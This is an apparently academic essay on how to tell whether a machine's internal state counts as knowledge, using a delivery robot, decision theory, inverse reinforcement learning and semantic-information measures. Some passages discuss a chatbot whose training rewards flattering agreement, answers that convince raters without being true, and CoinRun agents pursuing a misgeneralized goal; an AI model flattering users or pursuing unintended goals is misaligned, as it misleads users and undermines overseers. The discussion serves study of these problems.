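The easiest way to learn a machine's goal is often from its maker. The manufacturer built the delivery robot to find recipients, so even the first one off the production line has that goal. Design can also supply goals that feedback couldn't, as in another of Shea's examples, where a robot finds its way to a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. Shea leaves design out of his account of where content ultimately comes from, because the designer's intentions already have content. That omission matters for explaining how meaning arises in nature, but an investigator who only wants to identify a machine's goal can still rely on its documentation.

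People also use things in ways that their makers never planned or that evolution didn't prepare them for. Someone could use a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. In Shea's view, the glow worm then has a function from design that may conflict with its evolved functions.

The same can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose a thief always waits in the corridor where the recipient isn't, and rewires the steering so that the robot turns away from the side M indicates. The sensor is as accurate as before, but a correct M now leads to failure relative to the manufacturer's goal. It leads to success relative to the thief's goal, and on a consumer-based definition the "left" setting now means that the thief is on the right.

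Philosophers who write about AI disagree about whether intentions can give functions to parts that nobody designed. Engineers don't write the internal components of a neural network by hand, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that these components lack such functions because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about them. To get around this, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a whole system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component then has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows about it. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually long in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted durable concrete, so the minerals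 had the function of forming them.

This seems right about the concrete, and it means M could have a function even if the manufacturer had trained the robot's controller instead of wiring it. But the definition doesn't rank designers above users, so if they want different things, the system has several deployment functions at once and the investigator still has to choose between them. Whichever intention they choose, the goal usually doesn't mention the machine's knowledge. For example, "deliver the parcel" mentions only what should happen to the parcel.

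### Stipulation

Control engineers routinely define success by choosing a set of states. For a heating system, the set might contain every state in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C. Let *f*(*a*, *w*) be the outcome of action *a* when the world is in condition *w*, and let 𝒢 be the chosen set of outcomes. The score S(*a*, *w*) is 1 if *f*(*a*, *w*) is in 𝒢 and 0 otherwise. As long as the investigator describes these outcomes in physical terms, they can define the goal without referring to what the system knows.

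Stipulation works for Swampman and for machines with no surviving records. It also works for goals that nobody intended, which is useful in safety research. The owner of Flint's vacuum cleaner can stipulate that success means not getting switched off, then ask whether any of its internal states would help it succeed. He doesn't have to claim that the vacuum cleaner has this goal in any deeper sense.

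The drawback of stipulating the goal is that knowledge becomes relative to the observer. Two people can agree on every physical fact about the robot and still disagree about whether M is knowledge, because one wants deliveries and the other wants the robot in the left-hand corridor. Once they state their goals, they have nothing left to disagree about. Someone who thinks a machine either knows where you are or doesn't, whatever the observer wants, will find this unsatisfying.

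Stipulation can also make the definition too permissive, because almost any state that has content and affects what happens is knowledge relative to some goal. Suppose we have already established the content of a state K, and in every condition of the world a matching value of K leads to a different outcome from a mismatched one. An investigator can then define 𝒢 as exactly the outcomes that follow a matching value. If the description of each outcome includes the condition of the world, no outcome follows both a matching and a mismatched value, so the dependence inequality holds automatically. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the goal before looking at what the state does, and by choosing one that somebody has an independent reason to care about.

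Shea finds it inadequate to simply define the outcomes a system robustly produces as successes. He argues that a system's history explains why it has a mechanism suited to producing an outcome, while the mechanism explains how it produces that outcome. With a stipulated goal, we may be able to explain how the system reaches the goal but not why it has a mechanism suited to reaching it. The robot may reach a stipulated target today, but the target gives us no reason to expect the robot to relearn the route after a fault.

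### The goals of a trained network

Training resembles natural selection because it preserves the combinations of network weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. Butlin uses this resemblance to distinguish functions from goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning, meaning that it received the correct label after each image and adjusted its weights. Butlin says that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but, like a heart, has no goal, because the network's outputs don't affect which image comes next.

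Reinforcement learning instead gives a system a numerical reward after each action, and the action affects the next situation. One of Butlin's examples is a system that learned to play Atari games by estimating Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. It adjusts each estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. An action that earns no points now can thus gain value because it leads to a situation where points are available. For Butlin, this sensitivity to later rewards gives the whole system a goal. His sense of "goal" is narrower than the one an action-guidance definition needs, for which correct labels are a perfectly good standard of success.

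Suppose engineers used supervised learning to train a network to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. Butlin holds that the copy would not be an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to the later effects of its actions. He also accepts the historical verdict on Swampman. For someone who has to live with the copy, its resemblance to the original probably matters more than how it was trained, which is a reason to supplement history with a stipulated goal.

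Large language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, so their history initially gives them the function of predicting text. Developers then fine-tune them to give answers that people prefer. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this second stage can connect a model's internal states to the world. In a later blog post, they explain that training for factual accuracy preserves states that help produce true answers, and the truth of an answer depends on how the world is. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves.

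Others think a language model's history doesn't connect it directly to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* concludes that internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that the selection history of language models is connected to the world only through human raters.

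Shea's account offers a way to approach this dispute. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. When a person rates a model's answer, the rating contributes directly, and the answer's truth contributes only if it affects the rating. A false answer that convinces the rater has the same effect. So the critics have the better case where ratings are the only feedback. Where a program checks the answer to a calculation, the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of that answer, so the case for accuracy as the goal is much stronger.

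The 2026 paper on deployment functions would set this history aside. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text. The paper argues that this suits interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, because they usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people currently use it for. That is a good reason to use deployment functions when repairing a product, but a weaker one when the worry is that training produced abilities that work against the people using it.

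Suppose a chatbot has an internal state K that tracks whether the person asking a question believes that antibiotics cure colds. K can qualify as knowledge relative to one goal and not another:

- Training rewarded answers that raters liked, and they liked agreement. The chatbot does better at this when K is correct, so K is knowledge relative to the training goal.
- The developer wants accurate medical answers. Whether antibiotics cure colds doesn't depend on what the person believes, so a correct K gives no advantage here, and it does harm if it makes the chatbot agree with a mistake.
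- A user asks the chatbot to find and correct any misconception in her message. Now it needs K to find the misconception, so K is knowledge relative to her request.

An investigator looking for flattery should test K against the training goal, because a test against the developer's goal would miss what makes the flattery work.

Developers often want a chatbot to be honest as well, but honesty can't serve as the goal in this definition. Whether an answer is honest depends on what the chatbot takes to be true, so the investigator would already need some access to its knowledge to score the answer. Accuracy avoids this problem because the investigator can check an answer against the world without looking inside the chatbot. But an honest answer can be inaccurate, as when a chatbot sincerely repeats a mistake.

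## When goals and knowledge must both be read from behavior

Suppose somebody finds the delivery robot with no manual and no trace of its maker. They can follow it on as many trips as they like, and they see that it turns left when M reads "left" and right when M reads "right". At least two explanations fit these turns. The more obvious one is that the robot wants to find the recipient and believes what M indicates. The other is that it wants to avoid the recipient and always believes the opposite of what M indicates. In that case, when M reads "left", the robot thinks the recipient is on the right, so it goes left to get away.

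On the first explanation, the robot's belief is true on 90% of trips and could well be knowledge. On the second, it is false on 90% of trips, and the robot keeps running into the person it is trying to avoid. Such a robot would be very badly built, but we can't rule this out by watching it, because it would go to exactly the same places on either explanation.

### Trading beliefs against payoffs

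Other explanations fit the robot's behavior without attributing so much failure to it. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff. To calculate an action's expected payoff, they multiply its payoff in each possible state of the world by the probability the agent gives that state, then add up the results.

Suppose M reads "left", the robot is 90% confident that the recipient is on the left, and a delivery is worth 1 on either side. Turning left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and turning right is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Now suppose the robot thinks the recipient is equally likely to be on either side, but a delivery is worth 1.8 on the left and only 0.2 on the right. Turning left is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, and turning right is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The values are the same in both cases, so the robot would make the same choices.

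Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general form. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the agent gives to state *s*, and *u* the payoff of an action's outcome. Take any other set of beliefs *q* that gives every state some probability, and multiply the payoff in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Since

*q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u* = *p*(*s*) × *u*,

each state contributes as much as before, and every action keeps its expected payoff. One can even choose *q* so that the agent considers all states equally likely, whatever it actually believes.

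When M reads "right", the robot that has no idea where the recipient is must swap its payoffs, so that deliveries on the right are worth 1.8. M then changes what the robot wants but not what it believes. An investigator could rule this out by assuming that M leaves the payoffs alone, but more than one explanation would still fit. If deliveries on the left are always worth nine times as much, the robot's choices fit beliefs with odds of 1 to 1 when M reads "left" and 81 to 1 in favor of the right when M reads "right". If the payoffs are equal, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of whichever side M indicates. M shifts the odds by a factor of 81 in both cases, so an investigator with a complete record of the robot's preferences could work out how much M changes its beliefs, but not what those beliefs are.

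In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit the maximization of expected payoff with a unique set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same payoff in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls this condition a convention that no choice could refute. Baccelli points out that descriptions with altered beliefs and payoffs satisfy the same axioms.

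He illustrates the problem with two currencies. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A bettor who cares only about dollars thinks the event has a probability of 1/2. If the prize is in dollars, she is indifferent between betting for the event and betting against it. If the prize is in euros, she values the bet against it twice as much as the bet for it. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her infers that she gives the event a probability of 1/2, while an observer who assumes this about euros infers 1/3.

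Frank Ramsey's earlier method requires the same assumption. It starts from an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If she is indifferent between winning a prize when the event happens and winning it when it doesn't, she supposedly considers the event as likely as not. But this follows only if the prize is worth the same to her either way. The robot's behavior doesn't establish that deliveries on the two sides are equally valuable. It is natural to assume they are because a manufacturer would presumably value them equally.

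Some decision theorists think choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent can influence which state comes about. Suppose the robot can phone the recipient and ask her to go to one side. A robot that values deliveries to both sides equally doesn't care where she goes, while one that values deliveries on the left more will ask her to go left. This test separates the two explanations only if the robot believes the recipient will do as it asks, and investigators would have to establish that belief too. Baccelli argues that influence isn't strictly necessary and that some alternatives to expected payoff suffer less from the problem, though he still finds the problem just as embarrassing. In an earlier paper on betting, he claimed that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Investigators could also ask the agent what it believes, but that doesn't help if they have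 reason to distrust its answers.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do, and represent it as a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. These methods usually assume that the person acts optimally apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption.

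They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy: *p*(R) = π. False beliefs, biases and forgetfulness are part of the planner. They suppose an observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and wants to recover R.

Without further assumptions this is hopeless, because every reward function fits every policy. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a planner and reward function. Three silly pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

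- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

A program for any of these needs little more than a description of π. Every pair that fits the person's behavior must contain enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much shorter. Sensible pairs are probably longer because they must describe human biases in detail. For example, people will pay more or less for something after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are longer but don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since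 someone could design a language that represents any chosen pair with a single letter.

An observer could recognize and discard the silly pairs, but every sensible pair has an opposite that is harder to rule out. In the opposite pair, the person wants the reverse of what they seem to want and also plans in reverse. If (*p*, R) fits the policy, so does (−*p*, −R), where −*p* is the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. The second pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The robot that avoids the recipient is one such opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share some such assumptions.

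### Assuming accurate beliefs

An observer can assume that the system's beliefs are accurate wherever anyone has observed it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call a system grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects there. They also assume that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the system's goal, and ask what the observer can then predict about the system in a new environment.

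In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The system has learned exactly how often patients are healthy after each treatment. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a better level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that perfectly fit all observations so far but lead to different treatment choices for the new patients. The table shows the share of patients who end up healthy.

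| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so they can't predict its choice, even though they know its goal and its beliefs about every patient so far. But they can narrow down the possible models a little. Let Δ be the success rate that the system expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0, once blood pressure is fixed. In principle, Δ could be anything from −1 to 1, but the observations imply that it is at least −0.4.

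The bound depends on what the observer knows about the system's goal. Suppose the system has developed its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90% of truly healthy patients as healthy. The lower bound on Δ then falls to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea of health relates to actual health, the bound falls to −1, and the observations give no information about which treatment the system will prefer.

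### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating beliefs and goals as a way of describing a system. An observer who takes this "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its goals given its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description lets an observer guess how bears will respond to a changing climate without claiming anything about what goes on inside a bear's head.

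McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, formalise part of this idea. They represent a system's goal and beliefs together as an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions with sensor readings and sometimes registers a success that the system can't see. An observer may attribute that goal and those beliefs to the system if its policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

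Every system fits at least one package of a goal and beliefs. If a system is taken to believe that success is impossible, any behavior fits, because no policy does better than any other. If the system never acts randomly, there is also a package that only its policy fits, in which it believes that the slightest deviation would permanently ruin its chances. So finding a goal and beliefs that fit a system doesn't show that it is an agent in any interesting sense.

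McGregor and colleagues also describe a case where a system's goal makes its beliefs look strange. Suppose a system only needs to succeed once, and there is a 90% chance that it already has, but it can't tell whether it has. If it has succeeded, it is now in environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it hasn't, it is in environment Y, where it needs action B. The best policy is always to choose B, because a second success is worthless. Someone who assumed that the system was trying to succeed now, whether or not it already had, would conclude that it believes it is in Y, even though the chance of that is only 10%.

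McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength that many packages of goals and beliefs fit one system, because this reflects the choices an observer has in taking the intentional stance. The observer also supplies the goal in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), and two observers may attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system. But Dennett thought the stance was much more useful for some systems than for others, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which attributions are better.

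### Did the agent want the coin?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The trained networks still handled the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

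Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They suggest that the agent had learned to move right rather than to get the coin. But they write that such an agent might also not recognize the coin in a new position, which sounds more like a lack of knowledge. The agent may never have wanted the coin, or it may have wanted the coin and believed that coins are always at the end.

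The same question comes up in another of their experiments, in which an agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It may have come to want keys. But collecting every key would also make sense if the agent wanted to open chests and believed that they still outnumbered keys.

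One formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle whether an agent has a different goal or a mistaken belief about where the goal is. It compares how well a path fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits a mechanism that isn't pursuing anything. In a small grid test, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a path and got stuck. But each candidate goal was to reach a particular square, so the method couldn't represent an agent that wanted to reach the goal's new location but was mistaken about where it was.

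Varied training greatly reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results are useful to engineers, but they don't show what the original agent wanted. A network trained on different levels is a different agent, and the new levels could have taught it to want coins or to look for them.

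A test of the original agent is more informative. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. This counts against the agent wanting to reach the wall or believing that the coin was right beside the wall. It doesn't rule out that the agent always believes the coin is a bit further to the right.

They also looked at the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This could be because the critic failed to recognize coins, or because it recognized them but didn't associate them with reward. The critic's highest estimates came just before the permeable wall, yet the actor, which chooses the moves, went straight through it. So the actor and the critic seem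 to have learned different goals, and it may be a mistake to look for a single goal for the whole system.

The actor most likely learned something close to a rule for moving right past obstacles. Pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level led to the same reward throughout training, so nothing forced the network to develop separate states for the two goals. If so, the question of whether it lacked the desire or the knowledge may not have an answer.

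Even when behavior doesn't settle what the agent's goal is, we can apply the action-guidance definition if we specify a goal, such as getting the coin. In levels where the coin has been moved, the agent usually runs past it. Whatever its internal states may represent, the agent isn't using them to reach the coin, so relative to that goal, it doesn't know where the coin is.

### Is the definition circular?

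A critic might object that an action-guidance definition is circular. It identifies knowledge by success at a goal, but if we have to infer the goal from behavior, we first need to know what the system believes.

A definition can require finding two things together without being viciously circular. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 each contain both unknowns, but together they determine that *x* is 7 and *y* is 3. Similarly, the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson held that an interpreter attributes belief and desire together, in whatever way makes the person seem mostly reasonable. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance also attributes them together.

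Behavior alone is like having only the first equation. Many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the robot's turns, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 10. An additional assumption can reduce this underdetermination. If we assume that the robot's beliefs are mostly true, we can rule out the version that is wrong on 90% of trips. Grounding is a stricter assumption of this kind. It favors beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 over beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5, because the recipient is on the left 90% of the time when M reads "left".

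But an investigator who assumes that the robot's beliefs are accurate can't then present their accuracy as a discovery. Suppose the investigator reasons that the robot evidently knows where the recipient is, concludes that its goal is to find her, and then argues that M must be knowledge because the robot is so good at finding her. That argument is viciously circular. The circularity comes from how the investigator identified the goal, not from the definition, since the goal could have been identified in some other way.

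Watching the system in more environments can separate goals that happened to coincide before, as the permeable wall did. It can't rule out a system that has both its goals and its knowledge backwards, because such a system would behave the same way in the new environments. New environments also don't show which goal is the right one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalized to the coin after it went on learning, without any information about reward, in levels where the coin had moved. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level are different things. Without rewards, though, its preference for the coin must have come partly from how its learning algorithm extrapolates.

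Giving a system many different goals reveals more about what it believes if the system follows instructions. Suppose M reads "left", and the robot turns left when someone tells it to find the recipient and right when someone tells it to avoid her. A belief that she is on the left explains both turns. The robot could also believe the opposite of M and want the opposite of whatever anyone tells it to do, but hardly anyone would take that explanation seriously. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough different goals reveals how its environment works, provided that the investigator knows the goals.

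Taking the goal from the system's history, its design or the investigator's stipulation avoids having to infer both goals and knowledge from the same behavior. Such a goal is enough to decide whether a state is knowledge relative to it, but predicting what the system will do requires evidence about the goal it actually pursues. In CoinRun, for example, the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin during training, but someone who used that goal to predict its movements in the new levels would usually have been wrong.

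Looking inside the system can provide some of that evidence, but changing a state and observing the effect may not be enough. If someone flips M, the robot turns the other way, as we would expect whether it wants to find the recipient or avoid her. It helps more to look at where a state comes from and what else uses it. A state is probably functioning as a belief if the sensors update it and the system uses it for many different goals. It is more likely to be functioning as a goal if it stays the same as new information arrives and determines which outcome the system works toward. The delivery robot has no such goal state, only a connection from M to the steering. There is therefore no hidden fact about whether it wants to find the recipient or avoid her, and its goal has to come from somewhere else.

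## Measuring how much success depends on a state

After settling on a goal for the delivery robot, an investigator can measure how much the robot's success depends on the memory bit M. The investigator lets the sensor set M as usual, changes M before the steering reads it, and compares the rate of deliveries with the rate when M is left unchanged.

### Scrambling the state

A convenient way to scramble M is to replace its value with the one from another trip picked at random. M is then "left" as often as before and never takes a value the steering can't handle. So if deliveries fall, the likely cause is that M no longer correlates with the recipient's position.

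When nobody interferes, the robot finds the recipient on 90% of trips. Scrambling M makes it match the recipient's side only half the time, so the success rate falls to 50%. Inverting M sends the robot the wrong way whenever the sensor was right, so the success rate falls to 10%.

The amount of information in M can't explain these results. The recipient's side is initially uncertain by one bit. Someone who reads M is still uncertain by

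−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so M carries about 0.53 bits. An inverted M carries just as much, because anyone who knew about the inversion could read it backwards. The steering doesn't read it backwards, so the robot fails on 90% of trips with as much information as it had before.

The robot could also have a log, where a second sensor that is never wrong records the recipient's side on every trip. The log would carry a full bit of information about the recipient's side, but scrambling it wouldn't change any of the robot's turns, because nothing reads it.

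| Intervention | Deliveries | Bits in M | Bits in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| Scramble M | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Invert M | 10% | 0.53 | 1 |
| Scramble the log | 90% | 0.53 | 0 |

Scrambling measures how much the robot relies on M with its present steering, not how well a robot could do without M. Suppose 90% of recipients are on the left and the sensor is correct 90% of the time on either side. M then reads "left" on 82% of trips, and scrambling it at that rate cuts deliveries from 90% to about 76%. But a robot with no memory that always turned left would also deliver 90% of its parcels. If the value of information is what it adds to the best one could do without it, M adds nothing in this building. The action-guidance definition is about the system as it is, so the fall to 76% is the relevant figure, but it doesn't mean that the robot needs a sensor.

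The investigator also has to run enough trips. With 100 trips of each kind, luck alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about ten percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 50% is unmistakable. Detecting a fall of one point would take many thousands of trips. If the delivery rate doesn't seem to change, the state may still have an effect too small to detect with the number of trips run.

### Semantic information

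Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, make a similar comparison but use the same goal for every system, which is to go on existing. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for this. Their method for information already stored in the system has four steps:

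1. Choose what counts as the system and what counts as its environment, a length of time, and how likely each combination of starting states is.
2. Choose a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists when the time is up.
3. Compare V after a normal start with V after a start that pairs the system's states with the environment's at random. The difference is the value of the information.
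4. Scramble only some of the information, and look for the smallest amount that keeps V at its normal level. That amount is the semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for V, Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system ends up in state *x*. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many states. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make up a living bacterium, so if its entropy is high, it is almost certainly dead. Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, though, and they point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. An investigator who can list the states in which a system survives could instead use the probability that the system is in one of them.

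Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble into dust within a year, so a rock's enormous mutual information with its field has almost no value. Moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean makes little difference to them over an hour. But birds that remember where they hid their food are more likely to die if moved to random surroundings, because they can't find it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent that lives in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent has an internal target state that correctly records where the food is. It moves toward this target, eats if it comes within one location of the food, and dies after five steps without eating.

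The target carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can reach food in any of the middle three locations without moving, so scrambling can mix these up without affecting whether it reaches food. The agent only needs to distinguish "far left", "far right" and "somewhere in the middle", which have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That takes about 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information.

Scrambling everything lowers the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits. In the model, a scrambled agent starves if the food is at one end and the agent's target isn't one of the two locations nearest that end, which happens in about 2/5 × 3/5 = 24% of runs. Most of the 22.1 bits comes from Kolchinsky and Wolpert giving the dead state 100 bits of entropy. A different entropy for death would change the value of the information but not its amount, 1.37 bits, so the amount is the more robust result.

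They also simulated an agent that walks away from its target. It has the same 2.32 bits and 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of the information is −13.7 bits. The amount of semantic information therefore includes anything that makes a difference, even a harmful one, so identifying knowledge also requires checking the sign of the value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe negative value as a way for a system to misrepresent the world. That seems wrong in this case, since the agent has the target right every time and the fault is in how it moves.

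Their method identifies which distinctions in the environment matter, but not which part of the system records them. Suppose we apply it to the whole delivery robot, measuring deliveries instead of viability. The only distinction is between left and right, and blurring it cuts deliveries to 50%, so we have to keep the full bit that M and the log jointly carry. The unread log then counts toward the semantic information. We have to scramble M and the log separately to discover that nothing uses the log.

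Survival is also only one of many possible goals. M adds nothing to the robot's survival over a day, but it may add a lot over a year if the owner scraps robots that miss deliveries. Shea describes a robot that finds a power source in order to blow itself up. Measured by survival, its knowledge of where the source is would have negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, and they defend their choice by arguing that existing is a precondition for almost any other goal. That argument is reasonable for bacteria but less so for machines that people build to be used up.

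Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried the approach on a simulated forager. It detects food within a distance *R*, turns toward it and collects anything within a shorter distance *r*. They added noise to its sensor so that its heading could be wrong by up to 180η degrees, where η runs from 0 to 1. Each detection gives the forager log₂(1/η) bits about the direction of the food. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

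The forager's expected lifetime barely changed until η reached

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(*r*/R),

and then dropped steeply. A forager that heads slightly off course still gets the food if it passes within *r* of it. If it senses twice as far as it can reach, errors of up to 30 degrees are harmless, η_c is 1/6, and it needs only log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per detection. So an investigator who adds a little noise to a state and sees no effect shouldn't conclude that the system isn't using it.

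Even a forager with a useless sensor runs into food by accident, and where food is plentiful enough it rarely starves. How much a sensor matters can therefore depend heavily on the environment. Sowinski and colleagues warn that the full calculation may be intractable for realistic systems. They simplified theirs by tracking only the nearest piece of food, the forager's direction, and whether it had a target.

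### Flint's relocation test

Scrambling a particular state requires knowing where it is, but Flint proposed a test that doesn't. It moves a system from one environment to another partway through, and compares how the system does there with how it would have done if it had been there from the start. It then repeats this for many similar environments. The more consistently the move hurts the system's performance, the more knowledge the system had accumulated about the first environment.

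A system can become more fragile as it gains knowledge, although we usually expect knowledge to make it more adaptable. Flint gives the example of a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, the computer has a good chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is, because it still has time to search. As it makes observations, it settles on an estimate of the satellite's position. Just before it transmits, it will almost certainly succeed if the estimate is right and fail if someone has moved the satellite. The computer has become more fragile because it has committed to one position, which it has to do to reach the satellite with its only message.

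Knowledge that makes someone more flexible also has this effect. Flint imagines someone who grows up in a community without technology and then learns to use a search engine. The skill helps them find food, housing and health care, but it also makes them worse off in any world where search engines give false answers. Learning it is still worthwhile in a world where search engines are mostly accurate.

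Three go-karts show how the test separates knowledge from recording. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering in advance. If someone swaps a right turn for a left turn at the last moment, it takes the left turn worse than if it had planned for one. The second drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects a little and carries on, so the swap doesn't affect its driving. The third drives like the second but saves all its sensor data to a hard drive. It has more mutual information with the track than the first, but the swap doesn't affect its driving, so by this test it has less knowledge of the track.

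For the delivery robot, relocation changes the delivery rate by the same amount as changing M directly. If the recipient crosses to the other side after the sensor has set M, deliveries fall to 10%, as they do when someone inverts M. If we instead move the robot to a random junction, they fall to 50%, as they do when someone scrambles M. Relocation breaks the correlation by changing the world, rather than by changing the state as scrambling does.

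### How the tests can mislead

Redundancy can hide a state that matters. Suppose the robot keeps three copies of M and turns whichever way the majority indicate. Scrambling any one copy has no effect, because the other two still form a majority, but scrambling all three independently cuts deliveries to 50%. An investigator can test groups of states as well as single ones, but 20 states already form more than a million groups. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar problem when an agent knows about several equally good sources of food and can reach only one. More than one smallest set of information then preserves the agent's viability, so the semantic information is not uniquely defined.

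The opposite error happens when the intervention itself breaks something. If the robot's software checks the log for corrupted entries and shuts down when it finds one, scrambling the log carelessly will stop all deliveries, even though the log never affects which way the robot turns. Copying a complete, valid entry from another trip avoids this. In physical systems, scrambling can also add or remove energy, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave out of their analysis. Researchers who alter the activations inside a neural network face a similar problem.

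Relocation can also cause damage. A go-kart that has spent an hour on gravel may have worn tires, and so do worse on a wet track than one that started there, even if it learned nothing about gravel. The test also favors slow learners. If a camera-guided go-kart could work out a new turn in a hundredth of a second, the swap would hardly affect its performance, though it may know each turn better than a go-kart that learns more slowly. And the test doesn't detect knowledge that holds in both environments, such as how hard the brakes grip. To test for knowledge of a particular fact, the two environments should differ in that fact and as little else as possible.

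A negative result also applies only to the goal tested. Scrambling the log doesn't affect deliveries, but if an office starts using the log to bill customers, scrambling it will produce wrong bills. The log is then knowledge relative to correct billing, with the office as its consumer. A system whose response is built in may have no state to scramble.

### The map that nobody used

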